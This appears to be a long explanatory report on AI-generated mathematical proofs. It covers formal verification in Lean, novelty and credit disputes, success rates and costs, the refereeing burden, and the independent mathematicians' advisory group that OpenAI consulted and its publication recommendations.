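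The tool would not have helped with problem 124 either, because a challenge file copied from the web page would have contained the easier question, and Aristotle's proof would have passed. The file has to come from someone who knows the intended question.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is much harder in some cases than in others. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. But in November 2025, Buzzard noted that Mathlib could not yet state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, because it lacked both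 of the quantities the conjecture compares. When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, the author has to write them and a referee has to read each one. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

### Is the result new, and whose ideas does it use?

Buzzard's other condition for problem 124 was that nobody had already solved it. The kernel cannot check this, because a proof copied from a 1970s journal is as valid as a new one. A month earlier, OpenAI's staff had announced old solutions to ten Erdős problems as new.

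Novelty is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution the model has seen towards combining known techniques in ways that would count as research if a person did it. They warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work, and that a small change to an old method may solve even a famous problem. The August proof that non-sofic groups exist is awkward to classify. Andreas Thom, whose 2019 paper supplied part of the key step, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American.

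Earlier work usually gets credit only if someone who knows it reads the new paper. After the October release, Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of smooth space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Stephen Miller had reacted to a similar discovery in August by accusing OpenAI of misconduct.

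Both men recognised the ideas because they had worked on them. A Lean file records which library theorems a proof uses, but not which ideas a model took from papers and rewrote. Someone has to search for those sources separately, and needs to know the subfield to do it well.

### Does anyone understand it?

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, January 2026) translates a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle back into ordinary mathematics. People regarded the proof as the first full solution of an Erdős problem by AI alone. The theorem was already certain, so the translation was meant to let more people read the proof.

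Reading a verified proof can also reveal more than the verified theorem. GPT-6 Astra settled Erdős problem 74, a question about graphs, by proving that a slowly growing function with a certain property exists. The Lean theorem does not identify the function. When Adamczewski and Bloom looked at the argument, it appeared to work for a specific function of about the size of log n/log log n.

Problem 1 is a larger example of the same thing. It concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different totals, such as the powers of two 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. The proof doesn't show how large n has to be. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast it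 in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural. He and Adamczewski think a little more work could also show how large n must be. They are confident that these proofs are correct, but write that people have not yet properly "digested" them, and they call their own summaries placeholders until experts write full papers.

Whether people need to do this work at all is debatable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but adds that it won't persuade anyone happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas instead. Future models may well be able to do both.

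### How many problems did the model try?

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". An example with invented figures shows why the denominator matters. Suppose two models each solve 100 open problems, and one in twenty of each model's failed attempts still produces a wrong proof that looks right.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 200 | 10,000 |
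| Problems solved | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Wrong proofs that look right | 5 | 495 |
| Share of all apparent proofs that are wrong | 5% | 83% |

A press release about 100 solutions would read the same for Model A and Model B, but a mathematician could reasonably expect Model A to solve a given problem. Model B is useful mainly to somebody with a long list of problems and a large budget, and its 100 successes may be the easiest problems on the list.

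The last row matters for checking. Without Lean, a specialist who opened one of Model B's papers would probably be reading a wrong proof. Requiring a Lean proof removes that difference between the models, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs, but it doesn't change the difference in their success rates.

Adamczewski and Bloom recorded how many problems the models attempted as well as how many they settled. Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 open Erdős problems, which gave 68 formal conjectures. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the others settled none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five. It settled problem 74 in all six attempts, but two of the other problems in only one attempt out of three. Another 172 completed attempts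 on 56 other conjectures all failed.

The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. Someone who published only the successful attempts could truthfully report a cost many times lower.

With the October release, OpenAI gave its own count of the problems it had posed to the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. That is still remarkable for research problems. Leech and colleagues also contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both figures could be accurate if the earlier problems were easier or the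 model had more time for each, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the problems and the effort spent on them.

OpenAI wrote that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average leaves out attempts that produced no result. If all 4,000 problems took that long, OpenAI used nearly eleven times that much computing per published result. The real multiple may be higher, because models tend to stop when they succeed and use all the computing time they are allowed when they fail.

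### What would several hundred papers cost specialists?

First Proof's second round gives a rough measure of how long refereeing takes. Harvard FAS reported that 30 mathematicians spent two days at Harvard in June 2026 grading the AI systems' answers. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions. If all 30 mathematicians worked both days, the grading took 60 person-days, or about one and a half per submission.

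At that rate, 100 papers would take about 150 working days. The 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would take one person about 1,100 working days, or five years of full-time work. That sounds manageable if a few hundred volunteers share the work.

This estimate is almost certainly far too low. First Proof's organisers chose questions to which they already knew short answers, whereas OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long. Its paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the problem of whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release. If the average paper took ten times as long as a First Proof answer, the total would be 50 years. The work would also be divided very unevenly, because a specialist in fluid equations cannot take over a paper on group theory from an overworked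 colleague.

Lean reduces the work of refereeing. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, says that 300 of 719 manuscripts had formalized main results, leaving more than 400 without, after OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error. Lean's kernel catches that kind of mistake. Referees of a formalized paper can skip the line-by-line checking, but they still have to compare the formal statements with those in the paper, look for missing references and judge whether the paper is readable. First Proof's referees judged novelty, citations and exposition as well as correctness.

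Journals do not usually pay referees, so universities and the referees would bear most of this cost. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that after the release mathematicians feared for peer review, among other things.

### ProofForum and other proposals

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, proposed doing some of this work in public. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), published the day after AGMAI's announcement, describes a website of the same name where anybody can post an AI-generated proof and others can find gaps, correct them, point out earlier work, or eventually certify the result. Trombetti compares the site to GitHub.

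ProofForum would give separate credit to the person who prompted the model, the one who found and repaired a gap, and the one who turned fifty pages into five that a student can follow. Trombetti calls that last job "humanization" and considers it real mathematics. He also wants the site to keep failed and uncertain attempts, so that several groups do not pay for the same computation. If people posted those attempts, the site would supply some of the missing data on how many attempts are made in total.

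A registry for Lean-verified mathematics, Palomar, already exists. Trombetti welcomes it but thinks certificates are not enough, because the most valuable part of a paper may be an argument on page twelve that someone later uses in a different field.

Under his proposal, if many people posted AI-written papers without checking every detail, the site would fill with proofs much faster than volunteers could read them. He says he has done this himself, with papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection in group theory. Public credit might attract some readers, but probably not many unless hiring committees valued it too.

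The Lean users' suggestions are narrower and easier to carry out. Rute wants standard challenge files for many open problems, so that people agree on the formal statement before anyone claims a proof. Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box that would tell visitors whether they had proved the Riemann hypothesis and, if not, what was wrong. Timothy Chow, another participant, thought well-known conjectures were manageable, but wrote that an average referee would find it very hard to make sure the Lean version of an ordinary theorem in a preprint matched the original.

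### What could an outside advisory group do?

An advisory group can help most with reporting the number of attempts. Only the company has the records, but publishing a summary takes little effort, and a group of respected mathematicians can specify what it should contain. AGMAI recommended such a summary in September. But a group without access to the company's logs has to trust the company's numbers.

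A company can also ask outside specialists to write or approve the challenge files, and can show a draft to the people whose papers the proof draws on before publication. Had OpenAI done this, Miller might have raised his objection privately in July. The group's members know whom to ask in many fields, while OpenAI's staff may not. But the members have no authority to decide who deserves credit when two groups disagree.

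Advice does even less to relieve the shortage of readers. A group can recommend that a company release its results in stages, improve the writing and pay for workshops, but it can't produce more experts in a subject that has only a dozen, or make any of them want to spend the next year on a machine's proof.

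## Why did OpenAI approach outside mathematicians?

OpenAI most likely approached outside mathematicians because the Fields medallists' declaration had made the company's way of publishing results a public problem, just as its internal model was producing more results than it knew how to release. A member of AGMAI has named the declaration as the cause, and OpenAI cited it too. OpenAI's main stated reason, that the model's pace had surprised the company's mathematicians, is believable but doesn't explain the timing. The Navier–Stokes dispute and a wish for better publicity probably also contributed, though nobody at OpenAI has said so.

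### How the group came together

In its announcement, AGMAI said that OpenAI had first asked some of the group's eventual members about an outside advisory board. With the company's agreement, they had set up an independent group instead and brought in the other members. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the mathematicians had declined OpenAI's offer. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," said Wood, who wanted the group to be able to advise any company. The two accounts are compatible if the mathematicians turned down the board and OpenAI then accepted an independent group. Neither account makes clear who first suggested the independent group.

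OpenAI therefore got something different from what it had asked for. A company that sets up its own board normally picks the members, sets their questions and decides whether to publish their advice. AGMAI's terms show what OpenAI was prepared to accept in September, but they are weaker evidence of what it wanted when it first got in touch.

According to Hairer, OpenAI did not initially contact all nine members. AGMAI wrote of "some of its members", in the plural, so the company must have approached between two and eight of them, and perhaps other people who never joined. Neither side has published the names. Gowers and Wood had commented on the unit-distance disproof in May at OpenAI's request, so the company already knew at least two of the nine, but it may not have approached them again. Because the first members recruited the others, the group's make-up (three Fields medallists and a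 specialist in fluid equations, for example) is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

AGMAI, Hairer and Wood also have not said when OpenAI first got in touch. If Hairer is right that the declaration prompted OpenAI's approach, OpenAI made contact after 11 September. The mathematicians would then have had at most ten days to turn down the board, agree on an alternative, recruit the remaining members, find a host and put up a website.

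Such haste might explain why some mathematicians, including one AGMAI member, reportedly found the group's formation confusing. Internetua's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026) attributes this to The Verge, an American technology site, but does not name the member or explain what was confusing. The Ukrainian word it uses can also mean "convoluted". The day after the announcement, Hairer complained that basic facts about the group had "drowned in a torrent of misinformation", and began by setting out who had and had not been involved in creating it.

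Hairer also explained why he had agreed to take part. He thought recent releases of AI results combined "abject levels of scholarship" with very little effort at presentation. He argued that if mathematicians refused to answer when a company asked how to do better, they could hardly complain afterwards, and OpenAI could portray them as "out of touch luddites". He had also helped write a declaration that called on the companies to act urgently, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to open a channel to them. However, he called OpenAI's effort "belated" and "minimal", and wrote that it was legitimate to question why the company was making it.

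In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising the companies was useful, writing that they "could easily have hired a number of academic mathematicians" if they had cared about academic standards. OpenAI had hired several, so it must have wanted something from outsiders that its employees could not supply. Outsiders know many more subfields than a small staff does, which would help with a large release. Their reputations also do not depend on OpenAI, which would help with both repairing relations and publicity.

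### The model's pace

In its post of 21 September, OpenAI said it approached outside mathematicians because the model's speed had surprised its own mathematicians. According to Darth Sahara, OpenAI also accepted that mathematicians need to be involved in developing such tools, and called its work with the group a first step.

There is no good reason to think that OpenAI feigned its surprise. It published a selection of ten results on 1 August, and seven weeks later it had more than 100, from a model 24 days into its training. Some of the people at OpenAI who watched this happen are research mathematicians with friends and former students in universities, and they could easily have worried about how those friends and students would hear the news.

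The timing is harder to explain. In the 21 September post, "pace of its progress" links to a part of the Navier–Stokes post that apparently covers how Astra and the internal model performed on open problems. Unless OpenAI added that part later, it was already reporting on the model's progress on 8 September. Yet it published the most famous of the results that day without any advisory group. Surprise at the pace may have been necessary for OpenAI to approach outside mathematicians, but something else must have changed in the next thirteen days.

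OpenAI also did not ask for advice on the pace of its work. Darth Sahara reports that the company specifically excluded advice on how it should develop its internal mathematical models. The pace of AI development was a topical issue, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow model development only days before, as The Harvard Crimson noted. If OpenAI's main worry had been that mathematics was changing too quickly, it could have asked mathematicians whether to slow down, but it asked them how to tell people about the results.

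### The medallists' declaration

Hairer wrote that "the original impetus of forming this group was OpenAI's response" to the declaration. This is the most direct statement about the cause from anyone in AGMAI, but Hairer co-wrote the declaration and may overestimate its effect. He also did not say whether OpenAI had contacted him or one of his colleagues, so he may have been repeating what someone else told him.

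OpenAI's own post supports him, however. According to Darth Sahara, when the company explained the arrangement, it mentioned the declaration and its warning about using solutions of open problems to measure what new AI systems can do. OpenAI may not have said that the declaration caused it to act, but the dates are consistent with that. The medallists published the declaration on 11 September, and the group existed within ten days. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by the time Hairer wrote.

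OpenAI's request also closely matches part of the declaration. The medallists had complained about hasty write-ups and missing credit, and OpenAI asked for advice on preparing results for publication, presenting them and following academic standards. OpenAI did much less about their other main complaint, that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. It began its post about the group with the number of open problems its model had solved.

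OpenAI also faced serious criticism after its August release. Stephen Miller told Scientific American that the failure to credit earlier work seemed "completely systematic" to him. OpenAI responded with small corrections. It also had a programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which it said gave 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. It does not seem to have sought an outside board at that point, even though it had written in the same announcement that a technology company on its own could not answer the questions raised by AI mathematics.

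The criticism became much harder to ignore between August and late September. A few specialists had objected to particular papers in August, but in September, 25 of the best-known living mathematicians objected to the companies' whole approach, and thousands of others joined them. OpenAI also recruits mathematicians and wants them as customers, so it had reason to keep the profession's goodwill. This doesn't prove that the declaration led OpenAI to turn to outside mathematicians, but it makes Hairer's account plausible.

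### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Outside observers quickly connected the new group with the row over Navier–Stokes. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote on 21 September that he thought OpenAI had realised it had rushed out the proof and caused a controversy that overshadowed the achievement. "This post sounds like a good reset," he added. Europa Press' Spanish news report *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) described OpenAI in its headline as leaning on the mathematicians "tras la polémica" ("after the controversy").

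Reece made clear that he was guessing, and the Spanish headline gives an order of events but not a cause. Neither account was based on inside information. There is good evidence of the damage, since Axios reported on the day of the proof that questions about other people's unpublished research overshadowed the proof. But nobody has shown that the damage led OpenAI to contact mathematicians.

An advisory group on releases would also have been a poor remedy for most of Tristan Buckmaster's complaints. He objected to what OpenAI's staff had told him on two calls, to their wish to leave out his collaborator, and to the lack of a clear answer about training data. Darth Sahara's list of the subjects on which OpenAI wanted advice does not include its customers' data or its dealings with a rival's employees. Advice on professional standards might have helped with one part of the dispute, since an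 outside mathematician would probably have warned OpenAI against inviting Buckmaster to write a paper, without his collaborator, about a proof he had never seen.

The dispute may still have mattered indirectly, if it and the proof prompted the medallists to write the declaration, and the declaration then led OpenAI to seek advice. The two explanations would conflict only if OpenAI had approached the mathematicians between 8 and 11 September. Hairer would then be wrong about the impetus, and the Navier–Stokes dispute would be the most likely trigger.

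### The backlog of results

AGMAI's first task, which it called a "very specific challenge", was to help OpenAI plan how to publish the many important results the company had reported. This is direct evidence of what OpenAI wanted help with, and it gives the company an ordinary, practical reason for asking.

OpenAI's earlier releases show how quickly the work would have grown. In May, nine outside mathematicians commented on a single result. At that rate, 100 results would have needed 900 mathematicians, or the same nine working on little else for a long time. In August, ten results filled 249 pages, so 100 would fill about 2,500, spread over most areas of mathematics. The rush to prepare those ten had already led to missing references.

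OpenAI also wanted advice on which results deserved the most attention. The October release shows why this was difficult to decide. Leech and colleagues wrote that at least three of its 372 results were of the greatest theoretical interest, comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal. They also counted solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. A specialist might disagree with many of those rankings, and OpenAI would have risked another embarrassment like the "unsolved" Erdős problems of 2025 if it had relied on its own model's judgement.

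Correcting the papers took work too. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research at this level. The October figures can't show what OpenAI was thinking in September, but they confirm that releasing so much mathematics was a real problem and not a pretext.

However, the backlog explains OpenAI's questions better than its choice of advisers. A company that mainly needed help with 100 manuscripts would pay specialists in each subject, probably dozens of people, to read them. A small advisory board cannot do that job, but its members can advise on how a release should work in general, and other mathematicians are more likely to respect the advice because of who gave it.

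### Publicity

Hairer assumed that the companies would use the group for public relations. He wrote that it would be "very naïve" to think they would not try to spin whatever the members said. But he did not claim to know that publicity was OpenAI's reason for approaching the mathematicians.

OpenAI's announcement brought it favourable attention. The title and most of the terms were about an independent group of eminent mathematicians, but the first paragraph was about the model. When The Harvard Crimson reported that a local professor had joined the group, it also mentioned Navier–Stokes, the 100 other problems and the surprise of OpenAI's mathematicians. Thirteen days earlier, news of the company's mathematics had come with accusations about credit.

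Critics later argued that OpenAI was using the group's reputation to gain credibility. A day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics described AGMAI as the body "from whom OpenAI has claimed to derive its legitimacy" in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The association campaigns against the companies' conduct, so it was not a neutral observer. Its statement shows that opponents thought the connection valuable to OpenAI, but it is not evidence of what the company intended in September.

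The terms of the arrangement suggest that publicity was not OpenAI's only motive. Darth Sahara reports that members may give OpenAI unsolicited advice, comment publicly on its effect on mathematics and publish their own conclusions. The group can also change its membership without OpenAI's agreement. If OpenAI wanted only praise, it took a considerable risk by inviting nine prominent people to comment on its conduct, since at least one of them had just signed a declaration against companies like it.

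But that argument is weaker than it looks, because the mathematicians had insisted on independence. Once they had declined OpenAI's own board, the company had to accept their version or have no advisers, and they could have told people if it refused. OpenAI also gave up little by agreeing, since it could ignore any advice it disliked. A company would have accepted these terms whether it sincerely wanted to repair its relations with mathematicians or only wanted to appear to.

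### Testing the explanations

OpenAI's actions on 21 September help distinguish between the explanations. It published the number of results before the group had given any advice, and it asked how to release the results, not whether they were correct.

| Explanation | Does it fit the published count? | Does it fit asking only about release? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the pace | Partly: a warning has to be public, but this one named no problems | Yes |
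| The declaration | Badly: the medallists had objected to using open problems as benchmarks | Yes, closely |
| The Navier–Stokes dispute | Badly: another large claim could have started another row | Partly: much of the dispute was about something else |
| The backlog | Neither way: OpenAI could have asked for help without giving a number | Yes |
| Publicity | Yes | Partly: public approval of the proofs would have been worth more |

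OpenAI had to reveal that the results existed once AGMAI wanted to consult other mathematicians. But AGMAI was able to explain its task by mentioning "a large number of significant results". OpenAI added that there were more than 100, and that the problems were long-standing and came from most areas of mathematics.

OpenAI may have had a sensible reason for not naming the problems, since a list of solved problems would have shown everyone else with a strong model where to look. A rumour had been enough to make OpenAI itself start thousands of AI agents on the Millennium problems. But this would not explain why it published the total, which could not establish that OpenAI had been first to solve any particular problem. Publishing the total could warn mathematicians that many results were coming and advertise the model to everyone else, and OpenAI may well have intended both.

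The second fact rules out the popular reading that OpenAI doubted its own proofs and wanted experts to check them. It had asked for that kind of check in May, when its staff sent the unit-distance proof to Daniel Litt. By August, Lean was doing most of the checking for the results OpenAI published. In September, the company was confident enough to announce more than 100 problems as resolved before the group had begun its work. If it had wanted the group's verdict, it would have waited. Its confidence was slightly too high, as the October withdrawals showed.

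Asking for advice on how to publish the proofs also counts a little against the publicity explanation, since a statement from Gowers, Hairer and Witten that the proofs were right would have made a better headline. But OpenAI may have known that they would not give one, because nine people could not have read the papers in time.

### How the explanations fit together

The declaration is the most likely trigger. A member of the group and OpenAI's own post both support this explanation, and the declaration came in the short period between a major release made without an advisory group and the announcement of one. It also explains why the company turned to respected outsiders and asked them about academic standards. The explanation fits poorly with the published count, but companies often respond to only part of a criticism.

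The backlog gave OpenAI something to ask outside mathematicians about. It is hard to separate from OpenAI's stated reason, because a model that solves more than 100 problems in 24 days produces both the surprise and the backlog. Neither the declaration nor the backlog seems sufficient alone. In August, OpenAI had critics but only ten results, all already published, and it did not look for a board. On 8 September, it had a fast model but did not yet face the declaration, and it published the Navier–Stokes proof without a board. By 21 September, it faced both the declaration and a backlog.

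The Navier–Stokes dispute probably contributed by provoking the declaration and by making OpenAI warier of releasing results alone, though both of these steps are inferences. Publicity was probably another motive. The count is the best evidence for it, but it would also serve as a warning. All five explanations can be true together, since a company can be surprised by its model, troubled by criticism, short of readers and keen to look responsible at the same time.

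Different people at OpenAI may also have had different reasons. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a critic of the August release, had distinguished the company's mathematicians, who he thought were trying to credit others properly, from its publicity staff. If he was right, the mathematicians may have wanted advice because former colleagues were angry with them, while someone else decided to put the number 100 at the top of the post.

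The date of the first approach would reveal much about why OpenAI contacted outside mathematicians. Those mathematicians could publish the date at any time, along with what the company said it wanted. If OpenAI sent its first message before 11 September, Hairer's account is wrong. If it sent the message a day or two afterwards and mentioned the declaration, that would come close to proving his account.

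Other questions depend on OpenAI's internal records, which should show how many problems the model had solved by 8 September and whether anyone suggested consulting outsiders before the Navier–Stokes release. They should also show who first proposed a board and whether the company would have set one up if the medallists had stayed silent. Drafts of the 21 September post would be especially useful, because they might show who wanted the count included and whether anybody objected.

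## How independent is the group, and what did it advise?

AGMAI is independent of OpenAI in its pay, its membership and what it says in public, but it relies on OpenAI for information and cannot make the company do anything. On 29 September, eight days after announcing its existence, the group asked AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It added that labs that carry on anyway should, when publishing their results, cite earlier work, write readable papers, report their failures and pay for people to work out what the proofs mean.

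### Six tests of independence

No AI company pays the members for their work in the group, but the terms on AGMAI's website cover only that work, and some members have had other dealings with the labs. Gowers gets OpenAI's Pro models free. Gowers and Wood commented on the unit-distance proof at OpenAI's request, and Srivastava helped organise the second round of First Proof, which accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this amounts to a salary, and people with no such contacts would know less about how the labs work. Still, in September the website did not list members' connections to AI companies, though many journals ask authors to disclose theirs.

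The members must keep some things confidential. Hairer wrote that they had signed nothing limiting what they state in public or whose advice they seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". He did not specify these requirements, but they presumably cover unpublished results. A member who learned that OpenAI had already solved a doctoral student's thesis problem probably could not warn the student.

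Otherwise the members can speak freely, and their criticism of OpenAI is better evidence of this than any statement of the group's terms. They began their first recommendations by criticising the practice that had produced OpenAI's results. In late October, they publicly pressed OpenAI over a release that the company had held back until its Lean formalization was complete. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted AGMAI as writing that "there is no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". AGMAI expressed respect for the scientists OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but wanted everyone to have the same access.

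OpenAI chose which mathematicians to approach, and those mathematicians chose the rest of the group. No mathematical society elected or appointed the members. Tillmann is a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but AGMAI is not one of the union's committees. Hairer conceded that the nine "clearly don't form a representative sample" of mathematicians. All of them work in the United States or western Europe. None is a doctoral student or a postdoc, although people at that stage have the most to lose when a model solves the problem they are working on.

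It is less clear how much the members knew about the unreleased results. AGMAI's announcement of its first task does not suggest that they had read the proofs. They could write general rules without doing so, but they would need to see a particular paper to judge whether it credits the right people, and OpenAI's records to check how often the model had failed.

The group cannot delay a release, force a correction or demand records. Its members can criticise a company publicly or resign, and either would embarrass OpenAI because the members are well known. But Hairer wrote that the labs' publicity machine "dwarfs anything we could possibly come up with".

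### Was it right to join?

Hairer's case for joining was that mathematicians should answer a company's request for advice even if the company did not ask in good faith. He also argued that AI had already raised questions about attribution, priority and human understanding that would not go away. He wrote that mathematicians would settle many of these among themselves, but that it made no sense to take "a hard 'ostrich' approach" and refuse on principle to talk to the labs.

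He acknowledged that the labs could ignore the advice or spin it, and that whatever the group recommended would upset a sizable fraction of mathematicians. He also admitted that the nine might "end up doing a terrible job" of representing the profession. If a company ignores the advice, the members have mostly lost time. Spin is a more serious risk because the members make it possible by joining. A company can truthfully say it consulted nine distinguished mathematicians even if it then does something they advised against.

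Jerome Buzzi, who objected under Hairer's post that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians if it cared about academic standards, also asked whether mathematicians should instead spend their energy organising themselves and learning what the new tools can do. Hairer partly answered this in his post, since he expected that work to go on as well. Advising the labs does compete with it for time, but nine people advising them does not stop thousands of others from organising.

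The point about hiring is harder to dismiss, because much of AGMAI's advice was familiar to anyone with a doctorate in mathematics. An employee could have told OpenAI to cite its sources and define its terms. But OpenAI already employed mathematicians in August, and its sphere-packing paper still presented Stephen Miller's argument as new, so hiring them had not been enough. An employee could also hardly have asked the company in public to stop using its unreleased models on research problems, or collected hundreds of candid replies from mathematicians who distrusted it.

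### The request to stop

The September recommendations open with a request that labs "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that a company owns and controls. AGMAI had just described the models it meant as ones that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", so the request was about internal models like OpenAI's. ChatGPT is also proprietary, but anybody can pay to use it. AGMAI wrote that it did not endorse this testing, and that it was giving the rest of its advice because the testing was happening.

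A lab with a private model can work through a field's open problems before anyone else can try the same tool, and outsiders cannot rerun the model to see whether it would succeed again. The Leiden Declaration had raised this concern in June. Its press release, published by Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications as *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, begins by asking what happens if a proof is the work of "a proprietary AI model that academic researchers cannot access".

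AGMAI's request is narrower than the medallists' complaint about benchmarks. A lab could meet it by giving mathematicians the same model it uses, and still work on famous problems. Labs would still find the request hard to accept, because they test models before release to find out what they can do. First Proof offers a possible compromise, since its questions came from current research but its organisers already knew the answers. A lab could test a private model on such questions without using up any open problems, although the literal wording of the request would forbid even this.

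### The survey and the principles

AGMAI had asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies in about a week. The survey was about one case, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details. The group used the replies to write advice for any lab whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

It wrote that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality is the largest group, which may be less than half. The respondents were also self-selected, and AGMAI had promised not to publish anyone's reply without permission, so outsiders could not check how strong the support was. The survey shows that the advice had a substantial following among those who chose to respond, but not that most mathematicians agree with it.

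AGMAI based its advice on three principles:

1. A lab that produces significant mathematical results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
2. A lab that releases substantial results without human understanding must make sure that understanding follows, and should provide significant support for it, including money.
3. Mathematicians should develop that understanding in their own way. The labs should not direct it, even when the results are theirs.

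Prompt release matters because on 21 September mathematicians learned that answers existed but could not read them. It conflicts somewhat with careful release, since searching the literature and rewriting a hundred papers takes time. AGMAI did not set a deadline.

The principle about support rests on a view of mathematics that Henry Cohn, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had defended two weeks earlier. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) borrowed a programmers' term for the later cost of work done quickly and badly. Cohn argued that people cannot simply tell mathematicians what they want to know and get the answer, because people who are "missing crucial understanding" cannot work out what they need to know. On this view, understanding has practical value even for people who only want answers. The argument is strongest for users who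 are unsure what to ask, and weaker for an engineer who needs to know whether one particular formula holds.

If a lab both pays for the explanations and chooses who writes them, it can favour the results that make its model look best. Keeping the labs from directing the work addresses this problem. In May, OpenAI had picked the mathematicians who explained the unit-distance result.

### Papers that somebody understands

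AGMAI's advice depends on whether a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it. If so, the usual norms apply, however much of the work a model did. If the people who prompted the model do not understand what it produced, a longer set of rules applies.

| | A responsible mathematician understands the paper | The people who prompted the model do not |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Preprint | Repository that no AI lab controls |
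| Checking | Peer review at a journal | Formal proof, as far as possible |
| Explanation | Talks by the mathematician | Work by other mathematicians, with the lab's support |
| Prompts, time and cost | No special rule | The lab publishes them |
| Failed attempts | No special rule | The lab reports them when it releases many results at once |

The Navier–Stokes proof belongs in the right-hand column. Two weeks after the proof's release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the 25 medallists, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. The unit-distance disproof is closer to the left-hand column, because several outside experts understood it before publication. But none of them wrote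 it, and AGMAI did not say whether an outsider can be the mathematician responsible.

The division also creates a loophole that lets a lab avoid the special rules on prompts, cost and failed attempts if one of its employees studies a proof closely enough to take responsibility for it. It would be good for an employee to understand the proof, but readers would still not know how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

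### What a lab should do before it publishes

The group wrote five rules for papers that the people who prompted the model do not understand. It wanted the labs to do this work themselves, because language models make it easy to improve a first draft.

AGMAI's rule on credit is that a lab should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This responds to complaints like Miller's. Under the rule, Miller would only need to show that the argument was already in print, which is much easier than showing that the model had copied it.

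AGMAI also advised labs to have a model rewrite each proof as a traditional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements, instead of releasing papers "full of wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". The 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was the obvious example. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR. He uses AI in his own research, so he was not objecting to machine-written mathematics in general.

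AGMAI accepted that current models may not meet the standard expected of mathematicians in either respect. If they don't, mathematicians will have to do more of the work after release, and the labs should support them. But a lab still has to do the best it can with its models. This is a modest demand, since a company that can afford to have a model solve a problem can also afford to have one rewrite the solution.

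AGMAI asked labs to use scholarly repositories that no lab controls, that give each paper a permanent identifier for citation and that record every later change. It also thought it useful for readers to be able to comment on papers there. Hairer had complained of releases "on privately controlled websites", where a company can alter or remove a paper whenever it likes, which makes citations unreliable. In August, for example, OpenAI changed its claim about how long its ten problems had gone without progress.

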